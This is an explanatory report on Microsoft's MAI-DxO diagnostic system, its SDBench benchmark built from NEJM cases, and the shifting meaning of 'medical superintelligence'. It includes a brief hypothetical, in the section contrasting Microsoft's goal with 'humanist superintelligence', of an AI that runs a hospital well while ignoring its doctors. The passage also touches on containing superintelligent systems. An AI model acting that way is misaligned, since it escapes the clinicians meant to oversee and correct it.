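# Microsoft's "medical superintelligence": the claim, the Boston hospital study and the Mayo Clinic model

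## What Microsoft announced in October 2026

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO, or DxO) is research software that makes a general-purpose AI model work through a medical case roughly as a panel of doctors would. It asks about the patient, orders tests, weighs the results and then gives a diagnosis. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own AI models, developed it.

On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published the division's study of DxO. The same day, Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a post about where the company wants to take the work. "Medical superintelligence" is Microsoft's name for AI that would outperform the best human-led health systems at medical reasoning and coordinating care. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called the study's result a step toward it, according to Сизов's (2026) *Microsoft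 каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian version of an article from the technology news site TechCrunch.

The result came from a simulation. Microsoft's researchers took 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (the NEJM cases) and had both DxO and human doctors investigate them from scratch. DxO named the right diagnosis in 83% of them, against 36% for the doctors, who were generalists such as family physicians and could use textbooks and the internet. As Fox News pointed out in *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the comparison did not include specialists working together. Hospitals usually give patients this puzzling to a specialist or a team.

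Microsoft said it will study DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will receive their usual care while researchers compare the software's assessments with those of doctors. Microsoft is also training a healthcare model with Mayo Clinic, the American non-profit hospital group, and plans to release it in 2027.

Microsoft will also give researchers the test's scoring code and its method for estimating costs, and it will bring health research teams from across the company into Microsoft AI, as 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* for the Korean site inews24.

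### The people and the institutions

Suleyman has worked on AI for medicine before, with Dominic King, a doctor. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind later bought King's start-up, Hark, whose app helped hospital staff manage clinical tasks, and the two men launched DeepMind Health together. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division, and King followed a few months later. They have since set up a health unit there too, and King is the vice president in charge of health. Suleyman told TechCrunch that they are both true believers.

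Harsha Nori, head of AI in King's unit, is the third recurring name. He and King wrote *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the post that first presented DxO to the public. They date the unit's consumer health work to the end of 2024 and suggest why Microsoft wanted it. People were already asking Bing and Copilot, the company's search engine and AI assistant, health questions in more than 50 million sessions a day.

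Microsoft also has a commercial interest in DxO, which it regards as an extension of its business selling dictation and radiology tools to clinicians. Suleyman told TechCrunch that over the next few years the company needs first-rate products for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations while they decide on a patient's care. King has publicly justified the work by arguing that the biggest problem in healthcare is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply of it.

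Microsoft built both the system and the test, and hopes to sell what comes of them. That doesn't count against the results, but it makes the release of the scoring code more important than its place at the bottom of the announcement suggests, because outside groups can at least check how the scoring works.

Beth Israel Deaconess, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School, has already studied diagnostic AI with Google. They published a study in *The Lancet* in the same month as Microsoft's announcement. In it, AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic AI, talked to real patients while doctors supervised live. Google and OpenAI had both said before Microsoft did that their systems could match or beat doctors at some tasks. Microsoft will test an existing system at Beth Israel Deaconess, while Mayo Clinic is helping to make a new model.

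### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

King and Nori use the example of a patient who comes in with a cough and a fever. Those symptoms fit a cold, influenza, pneumonia and many rarer illnesses. The doctor asks how long they have lasted, whether the patient is short of breath and whether anyone at home is ill, then listens to the patient's chest. Each answer makes some explanations more likely and others less so. If pneumonia now looks plausible, the doctor orders blood tests and a chest X-ray, and diagnoses pneumonia if the results support it. If they don't, the doctor revises the list of possible illnesses and changes the next question to match.

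Doctors keep a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, and update it as they learn more. Much of the skill lies in choosing what to find out next. A good question can make an expensive scan unnecessary. A badly chosen test wastes money and time, and some tests, such as biopsies, carry risks. Doctors also have to decide when to stop, because they can't be certain about the cause of every cough and would do harm if they kept testing until they were.

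Microsoft calls this process sequential diagnosis, and DxO imitates it. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL, contrasts it with the usual approach in medical AI, where the model receives the symptoms, lab results and scans all at once and produces an answer. King argued for the sequential approach by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." DxO first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then chooses tests based on what it has found and revises its working theories as results come back.

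### Language models, benchmarks and simulated cases

The AI inside DxO is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Any ability it has to interpret a patient's details comes from the textbooks, journal articles and case reports in its training text, and from any extra medical training its developer gave it, rather than from medical rules entered by hand.

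DxO is a set of instructions and steps, which Microsoft calls orchestration, built around an existing language model. Microsoft tried it with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, among others, and got its best results with two of OpenAI's, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The highest scores therefore reflect both companies' work, and how much credit each deserves is an open question.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to compare systems under the same conditions. The early favourite for medical AI was the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the US. Within three years AI systems had reached near-perfect scores on it. King and Nori gave these scores little weight as evidence, arguing that multiple-choice questions favour memory over understanding and that an exam that reduces medicine to one-shot answers makes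 AI look more competent than it is.

Their alternative is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. A doctor or an AI starts with a brief description of the patient and must ask for everything else, one question or test at a time. Each test adds a notional charge to a running bill, so the benchmark measures spending as well as accuracy. It then compares the final diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, the one that counts as correct, which for the NEJM cases is the one the journal printed. The journal publishes one of these case records a week, from Massachusetts General Hospital, and chooses them for their difficulty. Many originally took several specialists to diagnose.

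The October study also used a second group of cases, which Microsoft's researchers drew from a large database of emergency department admissions. These cases are more ordinary than the NEJM cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). They partly address the objection that most patients do not have conditions unusual enough for a medical journal to publish.

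Both groups are simulations, though, and simulated cases differ from patients in ways that matter for everything Microsoft has said about DxO. In a simulated case, a clinician has already noticed a rash, for example, thought it worth recording and described it in the right words. A patient may forget the rash, be embarrassed by it, or mention it only as they leave.

Every NEJM case also has a known diagnosis, because an unsolved case would make a poor teaching exercise. Many real patients leave an emergency department without a firm diagnosis, and for them the useful decision is whether it is safe to go home. In a simulation, X-ray results come back as soon as someone requests them, and an unnecessary biopsy adds to a simulated bill without harming anyone.

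The simulation also stops at the diagnosis. EconoTimes points out that these cases cannot show how good a patient's treatment would be or how the patient would fare, and that the estimated test costs are not savings that any hospital has achieved. A wrong answer lowers the SDBench score, but the benchmark cannot measure whether the same error on a ward would lead to the wrong drug or be caught by a doctor an hour later.

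Still, it makes sense to begin with a simulation. Researchers can give every doctor and every model the same case, which never happens with patients, and they can find out whether the software works well without harming anyone.

### From June 2025 to October 2026

Microsoft had announced much of this before. It first published DxO and SDBench on 30 June 2025, in the post by King and Nori and a preprint, a paper released before outside experts have reviewed it. That work compared DxO with 21 practising doctors from the US and the UK, who had 5 to 20 years of experience and worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. In the post, King and Nori described DxO as a research demonstration not approved for clinical use, and conceded that it needed more testing on everyday complaints.

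Suleyman was less reserved. In a LinkedIn post quoted by GeekWire, he wrote, "We're taking a big step towards medical superintelligence." He told *Wired* it was "a genuine step", and Becker's Hospital Review based its headline on that remark, *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*.

Microsoft AI formed a superintelligence team under Suleyman in November 2025. In March 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot Health, a consumer health service. *The Architectural Roadmap to Medical Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast AI Unraveled, treated the launch and DxO as parts of one plan.

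The agreement with Mayo Clinic came in June 2026. Microsoft AI says in *Our values in operation* that it expects the model it creates with Mayo to improve Copilot Health, its consumer product. The model could therefore shape what Microsoft tells people who are using Copilot Health without a doctor present.

Suleyman described the result in October much as he had in June 2025, but the evidence for it had improved. The work had since passed peer review and appeared in *Science*. The researchers had added the emergency cases and tested newer base models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. They had also let doctors look things up. This addresses one of the fairest complaints about the 2025 comparison, and it helps explain why the lead, which Microsoft once put at more than four to one, is now a little over two to one.

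Fox News returned to the study on 1 November 2026 but reported no new results. Its article discussed the October figures and how far a simulation can be relied on.

Reports disagree on whether the Boston study has started. KSL described it on 22 October as the researchers' next step. 박 wrote on 23 October that Microsoft had begun it. EconoTimes called it planned on 24 October and noted that Microsoft had given no start date. King also used the future tense when he described the study to TechCrunch, so "planned" is probably right.

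## What "medical superintelligence" means

Microsoft has used the term since June 2025, but its meaning has shifted. In 2025 the company's executives mostly compared AI with individual doctors. Since October 2026 Microsoft has compared it with whole health systems, which are much harder to outperform and which DxO has never been tested against.

### The definitions since 2025

King and Nori used the term "medical superintelligence" only in the title of their June 2025 post and didn't define it. The post contrasted family doctors, who deal with a wide range of conditions, with specialists such as rheumatologists, who know one area deeply. King and Nori argued that no single physician could cover everything in the NEJM cases. In their view, AI doesn't face this trade-off between breadth and depth, and in many respects it already reasons better than any individual physician.

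In an interview just before the launch, Suleyman defined medical superintelligence as a model "multiple times better than the best humans in the world", with the breadth of all or most expert clinicians and the depth of any one of them. The interview appears in Antera News' *Microsoft's AI Health Research Nears 'Medical Superintelligence' Breakthrough*.

Suleyman has also set a much lower bar than being several times better than the best experts at diagnosis. Topol (2026), a cardiologist writing in the journal *Daedalus*, quotes his prediction about the "quest for medical superintelligence" that, within a couple of years, models will be better at diagnosis than "the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline".

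Another version came on 6 November 2025, when Microsoft AI launched its superintelligence team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that medical superintelligence would arrive in the next few years, with "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and "highly capable planning and prediction in operational clinical settings". This version lowered the standard for diagnosis from several times better than the best humans to expert level, but it also required a system to help plan care.

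By June 2026, the aims Microsoft AI listed for its model with Mayo Clinic included more personalised treatment decisions and better patient outcomes, as well as earlier diagnoses. This described a product and did not define "medical superintelligence", but it suggests that the term covers treatment too.

Microsoft's current definition dates from October 2026, when it published what Сизов calls a kind of manifesto on building medical superintelligence alongside the *Science* study. The company now uses the term to mean the ability to outperform today's strongest human-led health systems at medical reasoning and coordination, across all stages of care. It also wants to stop judging AI on isolated tasks, such as answering exam questions and making diagnoses, and says the AI should work with clinicians and health systems so that patients do better. Publishing this on the same day as a diagnosis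 score is surprising, and to Microsoft's credit.

### Which parts anyone could measure

To check whether a system had met the October definition, a researcher would need to know which people to compare it with, on which tasks, over how much of a patient's care, and by what measure.

The comparison is with today's strongest human-led health systems. There is no agreed ranking of hospitals by the quality of their medical reasoning, so someone would have to choose a benchmark. Microsoft AI more or less did so in its June 2026 post, which called Mayo Clinic "the world's leading hospital system". If Mayo is the benchmark, the organisation to beat is also helping Microsoft build its next model and will be the first to use it.

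A health system is harder to outperform than its best doctor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper about how AI might progress from human-level to superhuman ability, points out that people already combine their intelligence into organisations that are superintelligent compared with any one person. In that sense, a good teaching hospital is already superintelligent compared with anyone who works there. The paper suggests that large numbers of AI agents could combine their intelligence in the same way by dividing up the work.

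Medical reasoning is fairly easy to score where the right answer eventually becomes clear, as it often does with a diagnosis. It is harder to score for treatment, where two good doctors may reasonably choose differently. Coordination is even harder to score. Microsoft's research division writes that good results in healthcare depend on coordination "across people, systems, and time". In a hospital, this means getting the biopsy result to the surgeon, booking the scan before the appointment that depends on it, and noticing that the cardiologist's new drug clashes with the oncologist's. Hospitals can count delays, repeated tests and missed follow-ups, but Microsoft would still have to decide which of these matter and how to weigh them.

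"All stages of care" presumably runs from prevention and the first appointment through diagnosis and treatment to discharge and follow-up. A researcher could list the stages and test the AI at each one, but it is unclear whether the AI would have to be better at every stage or only overall. A system that was better at everything except looking after dying patients might meet the overall standard but would fail the stricter one.

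The biggest gap in the definition is the lack of a measure of performance. Outperforming a hospital could mean making more correct diagnoses, preventing more deaths, spending less or shortening waits, and a system might improve one of these by making another worse. Patient outcomes are the obvious choice, since Microsoft says it wants to improve them, but they take months or years to appear and depend on much besides reasoning.

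Microsoft has dropped the phrase "multiple times better", which was an awkward measure because accuracy can't go above 100%. If the best doctors diagnose 60 patients in 100 correctly, a perfect machine is only 1.67 times as accurate. An AI can be several times more accurate than the best doctors only on a test that those doctors mostly fail. The size of the improvement also depends on whether you count correct diagnoses or mistakes, and a company could pick whichever sounded better. A system that diagnoses 90 patients in 100 correctly, where doctors manage 60, is one and a half times as accurate but makes a quarter as many mistakes.

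So diagnostic reasoning is the only part of the definition that researchers can score as it stands. Somebody would first have to decide what counts as meeting the other parts.

### How it differs from other kinds of superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" usually refers to something much broader than medical ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Bloomberg (2025) credits with popularising it, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the AI industry now means a system that can learn any new task and do better than "all humans combined, at all tasks". He called this a very high bar and said it was very uncertain how anyone would contain such a system. Medical superintelligence is a much smaller claim, though still a very large one, since the system would only have to be better than a hospital at medicine.

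Suleyman's own term is "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and stays under their control. His November 2025 essay describes systems that tend to be specific to one domain and have limits on what they can do by themselves, as opposed to "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He lists medical superintelligence as one application, alongside AI companions and clean energy. But medical superintelligence is a separate idea, because it describes how well a system performs in one field. An AI that ran a hospital very well but ignored its doctors could meet the October definition without being humanist.

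In the essay, Suleyman also argues that a series of domain-specific superintelligences would pose less severe problems of alignment (making an AI act as people intend) and containment (keeping it secure and under control) than a general one. That is plausible for a system that only diagnoses, but less clear for one that coordinates all of a patient's care, because medical decisions draw on many fields. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a paper in favour of building many specialised AI systems instead of one enormous model, gives the example of a clinical decision that may involve the kidneys, the heart, hormones, drug interactions and scans, as well as official guidelines, what the insurer will pay for and how the patient is likely to behave. The paper concludes that one specialised system gives depth but not breadth, and proposes a coordinated society of them.

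A system like that would have broad influence inside a hospital. Suleyman's argument depends on the AI being narrow, but Microsoft has since widened the goal. To coordinate care better than human-led organisations do, an AI would presumably have to take over some of the leadership. Microsoft could keep it humanist by requiring people to approve the software's proposals, but that would limit how much the AI could improve on them.

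At the other end are narrow systems that match or beat doctors at a single task. Suleyman used to work on these. In a July 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, in *Inside Microsoft’s AI That Diagnoses Better Than Doctors*, he recalled projects on mammography and on head and neck cancer that aimed to predict whether a single scan showed cancer. "And that was the most we could do," he said. DxO handles a broader task but still stops at the diagnosis, so it falls somewhere between those systems and the medical superintelligence Microsoft describes.

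In a Substack newsletter, the researchers Reis-Filho and Chang define a similar term, "biomedical superintelligence", as a system that generates new biomedical knowledge. They argue that today's AI agents can sift complicated evidence and improve decisions, but that analysis cannot supply the result of an experiment nobody has run. Microsoft's medical superintelligence could meet its definition without discovering anything, by using what doctors already know more reliably than hospitals do. It would probably also help patients sooner, because much of what goes wrong in hospitals involves knowledge that somebody already had.

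### Four test cases

DxO has beaten doctors working alone but has never been compared with a hospital team, so its result can't meet the October definition. It doesn't meet Suleyman's June 2025 definition either, because the doctors it beat were generalists working on rare diseases, not the best humans in the world at diagnosing them.

The NEJM cases couldn't show that an AI is more accurate than a hospital, even if Microsoft recruited a team for the comparison. Each patient's own doctors and pathologists worked out the reference diagnosis, so the human-led health system automatically scores 100% on this test. That isn't a fair score, because the journal prints only solved cases. Still, an AI can only match the hospital's accuracy on these cases, or reach the same answer faster or more cheaply. To show that an AI was more accurate, researchers would need cases in which the hospital could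 be wrong and something else, such as a later biopsy, established the correct diagnosis.

**A system that diagnoses superbly but cannot coordinate treatment** would meet the lower bar in Topol's quotation, which covers only diagnosis, but fail the definitions of November 2025 and October 2026. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "supercompetent" for something close to this. The paper models teams whose members differ in their skill at two tasks and in how well they coordinate. Human teams reach a limit where the extra effort of coordinating outweighs the gain from size. In one example, two teams of seven produce 182.0 units of work between them, but a merged team of fourteen produces only 175.7. An AI is supercompetent if it beats every human at both tasks but still runs into that limit, and "supercooperative" if it gets past the limit without being the best at every task.

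Microsoft's definition requires both kinds of superiority, but a hospital might well prefer to have superior cooperation first. Software that diagnosed no better than a decent specialist but never lost a referral could do more good than software that diagnosed brilliantly but got its advice to the ward a day late.

The vocabulary is confusing because DxO does coordinate its simulated doctors, who debate with one another. Suleyman told *Wired* that this mechanism is "what's going to drive us closer to medical superintelligence", a remark repeated in heise online's *On the way to medical superintelligence*. Getting five simulated doctors to agree is a different job from getting a pharmacist, a surgeon and a family to agree, and AI agents are not always good at even this easier job. *Organizing Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which systems made of several language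 models failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. The causes included agents working at cross purposes and information lost in handovers between agents, problems that hospital staff also face. Newer models may well do better.

A hospital whose doctors already use the same AI is still human-led, so on a literal reading it is one of the organisations the AI has to beat. The comparison would then be between the AI alone and the AI with doctors. The AI alone could win only if the doctors made the results worse, for instance by overruling good advice. The natural conclusion would be to remove the doctors, which Microsoft says it does not want.

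The definition refers to today's health systems, so the comparison could be fixed at hospitals as they were in 2026, though even those doctors don't work unaided. Antera News reported in 2025 that about one in five physicians regularly used generative AI, and about seven in ten used search engines.

A more sensible test would treat the hospital and its AI as one unit and compare them with an equally good hospital without the AI. In *AI vs doctors*, a post on a BMJ blog, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) call the contest between doctors and machines the wrong question for healthcare, and want people to stay involved in the decisions. This comparison would answer the question they prefer, and researchers could run it as an ordinary randomised trial. It would also fit Microsoft's stated wish to work with clinicians. But if the hospital with the AI did better, "superintelligence" would be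 an odd name for the superior performer, which would be a human-led health system using good software.

A system could be more accurate on average but still make rare, disastrous errors. Antera News cites a 2023 estimate from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that misdiagnosis in emergency departments kills or permanently disables one patient in 350, or 20 in every 7,000. Suppose the hospital misdiagnoses 400 of those 7,000, most of them without lasting harm. An AI that misdiagnosed only 200 would make half as many errors, but if those errors fell mainly on strokes and heart attacks, it might kill or disable 40 people instead of 20.

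Language models also fail in ways that are hard to predict. In *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence*, Mullie (2026) writes that they can solve one problem and then fail on a nearly identical one. Mullie is a doctor and the chief AI researcher at Doximity, a network for American doctors that has its own AI tools to sell, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check this by asking a model the same thing several times. Colleagues can learn to plan around a doctor who is weak on skin conditions, but this is harder with a model whose weakness appears in one conversation and not in the next. A widely used model could also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed.

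A usable definition would have to set a limit on serious harm as well as a standard for average performance. Microsoft's October wording leaves this open.

### The dispute over the word

Suleyman makes the main defence of the term in his essay, where he says he wants to solve concrete problems rather than pursue a "directionless technological goal". Medical superintelligence gives his team a definite goal, and he argues that it would make world-class medical knowledge and treatment available everywhere. People who can't get to a good hospital have good reason to want that.

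The way the definition has changed partly supports him. Companies under pressure to show results tend to make their targets easier, but Microsoft made its target harder after its scores held up under review. It replaced individual doctors with entire health systems as the standard to beat, and added coordination. DxO is further from the October 2026 definition than from the earlier ones. Mullie's post shows another use for the term. He accepts medical superintelligence as a goal but argues that language models alone won't reach it, which would be hard to argue if the goal were only to pass an exam.

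The argument against the term is that it overstates a benchmark result. Carvalho and colleagues object more to the contest between AI and doctors than to the vocabulary, but they also say that the 2025 announcement's claims about lower costs and wider access to expert diagnosis were preliminary and unverified in clinical settings. The Stack asked in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* whether DxO was "finding zebras, not recognising horses". Medical students are taught to think of horses when they hear hoofbeats, meaning that common illnesses are likelier than rare ones. Kantrowitz raised a similar concern with Suleyman, who replied that DxO would almost certainly do better on everyday complaints because the training data contains more of them. This was a reasonable guess, but Microsoft was already using the word "superintelligence" without having confirmed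 it.

The name had also spread to the press by March 2026, when PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* used it in a headline while noting that the results were still under peer review. Suleyman's essay states that human doctors "max out at about 20%" on the journal's cases. According to King and Nori, 20% was the average score in the 2025 comparison, so some of those doctors must have done at least that well and probably better. The error is small, but it presents an average for doctors working under unusual restrictions as the limit of human ability, which a system would have to exceed to count as "superintelligence".

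The phrase "a step toward" is a bigger problem than the term itself. Suleyman used the phrase in June 2025, when the target was a model that beat the best individual doctors, and again in October 2026, when the target was a system that beat the best hospitals. Progress toward one target is not necessarily progress toward the other. Microsoft could resolve most of this objection by saying which part of its definition a result bears on.

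The term's meaning matters partly because its audience includes consumers as well as clinicians. Suleyman told Kantrowitz that he wanted to get the technology "in front of consumers as fast as possible", though also as safely as possible, and he included the people who already ask Microsoft's products about their health. Someone with chest pain who is deciding whether to call an ambulance will have only the name to judge the system by, whereas a hospital buying it can ask for the definition and the trial data.

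## How the diagnostic system and its benchmark work

SDBench supplies a case, DxO investigates it, and SDBench marks the answer. Doctors take the same test by typing into a chat window. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that became the *Science* paper, explains how DxO and SDBench work.

Each case also uses two other language models. The Gatekeeper has the patient's file and answers requests for information, and the Judge grades the final diagnosis. A separate program calculates what the tests would have cost. In the preprint, the Gatekeeper ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the Judge on o3, a larger one.

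### One case from start to finish

Nori and colleagues include a complete record of DxO working on a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published on 26 June 2025. They ran DxO on it the same day, so the base model can't have seen the article in training.

The case opened with a few lines about a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath and swollen with fluid. She had thickened soft tissue deep in her abdomen and chest, including around her heart. DxO then chose at each turn whether to ask about her history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis.

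DxO began with five questions, the most its instructions allow at once. The answers showed that the patient had been breathless for two months and had also been very thirsty and passing a lot of urine. Her medicines included desmopressin, which she had started eight days earlier. In two more turns of questions, DxO asked why she was taking it. The Gatekeeper replied that she had central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder, unrelated to ordinary diabetes, that makes the kidneys pass too much water. When DxO asked about recent scans, the Gatekeeper gave detailed CT and MRI findings of thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

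By now DxO had three leading explanations. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in the organs, ranked first. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare illness in which white blood cells called histiocytes build up around the body, ranked second, and lymphoma ranked third. DxO ordered some cheap blood tests, including one for the antibody IgG4. The level was normal, and Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of the list.

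DxO then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test of the biopsy sample for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All the results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease, so DxO gave that as its diagnosis. After an automatic prompt about whether it was sure and whether any further test would help, DxO repeated its diagnosis, which matched the journal's.

### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

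The Gatekeeper's file includes the final diagnosis, so doctors at Microsoft helped write rules to stop it from giving the answer away. It may reveal only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or test ordered. It doesn't interpret results or offer hints, and it withholds scans until someone orders them or asks about earlier ones. It politely refuses a request for "blood work" and requires the name of a particular test. If one finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, the Gatekeeper reveals it only in response to the exact test that would find it.

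In early trials, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the file had no answer. This happened often, because no published case records every test that a doctor might think of. The reply was itself a clue, because it suggested that the patient's own doctors had not ordered that test. It also discouraged doctors and models from trying reasonable alternatives. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without telling the doctor or model that the result is made up.

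Much of the evidence DxO received in the Erdheim-Chester case was invented. The printed record labels each reply as real or synthetic, though DxO couldn't see the labels. The BRAF mutation was real, but the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy findings, the leg X-rays, the list of medicines and the explanation for the desmopressin were synthetic.

The Gatekeeper had the diagnosis in its file when it wrote those biopsy findings, so they showed Erdheim-Chester disease. That is a reasonable guess at what a real biopsy would find, but real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue or give ambiguous results, and a model filling a gap in a file is unlikely to produce such a result. DxO still had to consider a very rare disease and order the right tests for it, which was the harder part.

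### Marking the answer and adding up the bill

Two doctors can describe the same illness in different words, so the Judge has to compare meanings. One doctor might write "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, while another also names the bacterium, and both would treat the patient the same way. The Judge checks the disease, its cause, its location in the body, how specific the answer is and whether anything is missing, then gives a score from 1 to 5 on a scale that doctors wrote.

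| Score | What the answer looks like | Likely effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The reference diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | None |
| 4 | The right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong | Treatment stays largely the same |
| 3 | The right kind of disease, with a major error about its cause or site | Different tests or a different outlook |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance | Tests head in the wrong direction |
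| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Probably harmful |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers chose this cut-off because any answer that scores at least 4 would lead to much the same care. A correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one scores only 3, so doctors and models can't improve their chances by naming several diseases.

The bill consists of charges for doctor's visits and tests. Each visit costs a flat $300, which covers any number of questions and examination findings in a row. Ordering a test ends the visit. A language model translates each test order into the standard codes that American hospitals use for billing, and the software looks up those codes in a 2023 price list from a large US health system. This worked for more than 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated prices for the rest.

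Nori and colleagues put a price on tests mainly to stop a model from ordering every test. They also use cost as a rough stand-in for other drawbacks, such as discomfort and delay, though it is sometimes a poor one because a cheap test can be risky and an expensive scan can be painless. The total excludes the patient's travel, the time doctors spend reporting results, and the cost of running the AI, which was about 15 cents a case.

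The flat fee also makes old results very cheap. In the Erdheim-Chester case, DxO got its CT and MRI findings for just the price of the visit by asking about earlier scans, as a real doctor would.

DxO could ask up to five questions or order up to three tests in a turn, while the doctors made one request at a time because that was easier in the chat window. To test the effect, the researchers ran DxO both ways on 56 cases. Its accuracy was identical, but the average bill fell from $5,084 to $3,991 when it made single requests. Making one request at a time may therefore have lowered the cost of the doctors' diagnoses too.

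### Five roles for one model

DxO's panel of doctors is a single language model playing five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every new finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests whose results would best distinguish between the leading diagnoses.

Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis by pointing out findings that don't fit and suggesting tests that could disprove it. This role exists because doctors and language models both tend to anchor, meaning they settle on an early idea and then read later evidence as support for it. Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and can veto an expensive test that is unlikely to reveal much. Dr. Checklist silently checks that test names are valid and that the panel hasn't contradicted itself.

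The researchers describe Dr. Hypothesis's updating as Bayesian, which means that the probability of each disease changes according to how likely the new finding is in patients with that disease. The IgG4 result shows how this works, although the numbers here are invented. Suppose the panel starts with a 50% chance of IgG4-related disease, 30% for Erdheim-Chester disease and 20% for lymphoma, and that a normal IgG4 level turns up in 30% of patients with the first disease and 90% of patients with either of the others. Multiplying each disease's starting probability by its rate of normal results gives 0.15, 0.27 and 0.18. Dividing each by their total, 0.60, gives new probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. Erdheim-Chester disease is now first and IgG4-related disease last, which is the order DxO arrived at.

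Earlier programs did this arithmetic explicitly. Nori and colleagues trace sequential diagnosis by computer back to a 1968 system for kidney disease, and later researchers built others for pathology and trauma. Some performed at expert level, but few hospitals adopted them because specialists had to supply a probability for every link between a finding and a disease. Eric Horvitz, who worked on several of these systems, also co-wrote the DxO study.

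DxO avoids that labour by relying on what the language model learned in training, but this means its probabilities are the model's own estimates. 박 relays Microsoft's explanation that DxO precisely measures the expected value and cost of tests. That is fair for cost, because the software can look up a price, but the value of a test, at least in the preprint, depends on the model's judgement.

The five roles also draw on the same model's knowledge, so none of them can suggest a disease the model has never learned about, whereas five human doctors would have trained in different places and seen different patients. The panel adds a routine that makes the model reconsider its first idea and check the price before it acts.

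### How a round ends

The roles discuss the case in what Microsoft calls a "Chain of Debate". In the Erdheim-Chester record, the visible part of this debate is only a few short lines. Before the blood tests, for example, Dr. Challenger noted that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that measuring IgG4 first was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship confirmed that there were no duplicate tests and approved the order.

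The panel ends each round by asking questions, ordering tests or, if it is certain enough, giving a diagnosis. After questions or tests, the panel receives the Gatekeeper's replies and starts another round.

Nori and colleagues tested five versions of this panel. Of the two simplest, one diagnoses from the opening summary alone, and the other can ask questions but can't order tests, so it always costs $300.

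The budgeted version has a spending limit. A separate call to a language model keeps a running total and estimates the price of each test the panel proposes, and the panel can then cancel tests it no longer judges worthwhile. The unconstrained version has no limit and is not shown a running total, though Dr. Stewardship still argues for cheaper tests.

The ensemble version runs several unconstrained panels independently on the same case, and another panel chooses the best answer. Its cost includes every test ordered by any of the panels, excluding duplicates. In a hospital, the patient would have to undergo all of these tests. This version produced the figure of up to 85% in King and Nori's post.

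With o3 as the base model, the average bill was about $2,400 for one budgeted setting, $4,700 for the unconstrained version and $7,200 for the ensemble, while accuracy rose only from about 80% to 85.5%. A hospital might well prefer the cheapest setting, although a missed diagnosis can cost far more than the tests that would have caught it, and SDBench doesn't include that cost.

### Hand sanitiser and scurvy

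The preprint's clearest example of what the panel adds is a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who was poisoned by drinking hand sanitiser. The opening summary didn't mention the sanitiser, so the doctor or AI had to find out about it.

The researchers first gave the case to o3 without DxO. It settled on the explanation that antibiotics had harmed the patient and ordered expensive investigations, including a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. It kept this explanation after the tests and gave the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431.

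With DxO, the same model started from the timing. In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis pointed out that the patient might have been exposed to something poisonous in the hospital. The panel asked directly about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted to drinking it. DxO then ordered a test for toxic alcohols, which found raised acetone. The body produces acetone when it breaks down isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient of some hand sanitisers.

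DxO diagnosed the case correctly for $795. At least $300 of that was for talking to the patient, so the tests cost no more than $495. Almost all of the saving came from asking a good question early.

A real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser, so the $795 depends partly on a very cooperative one.

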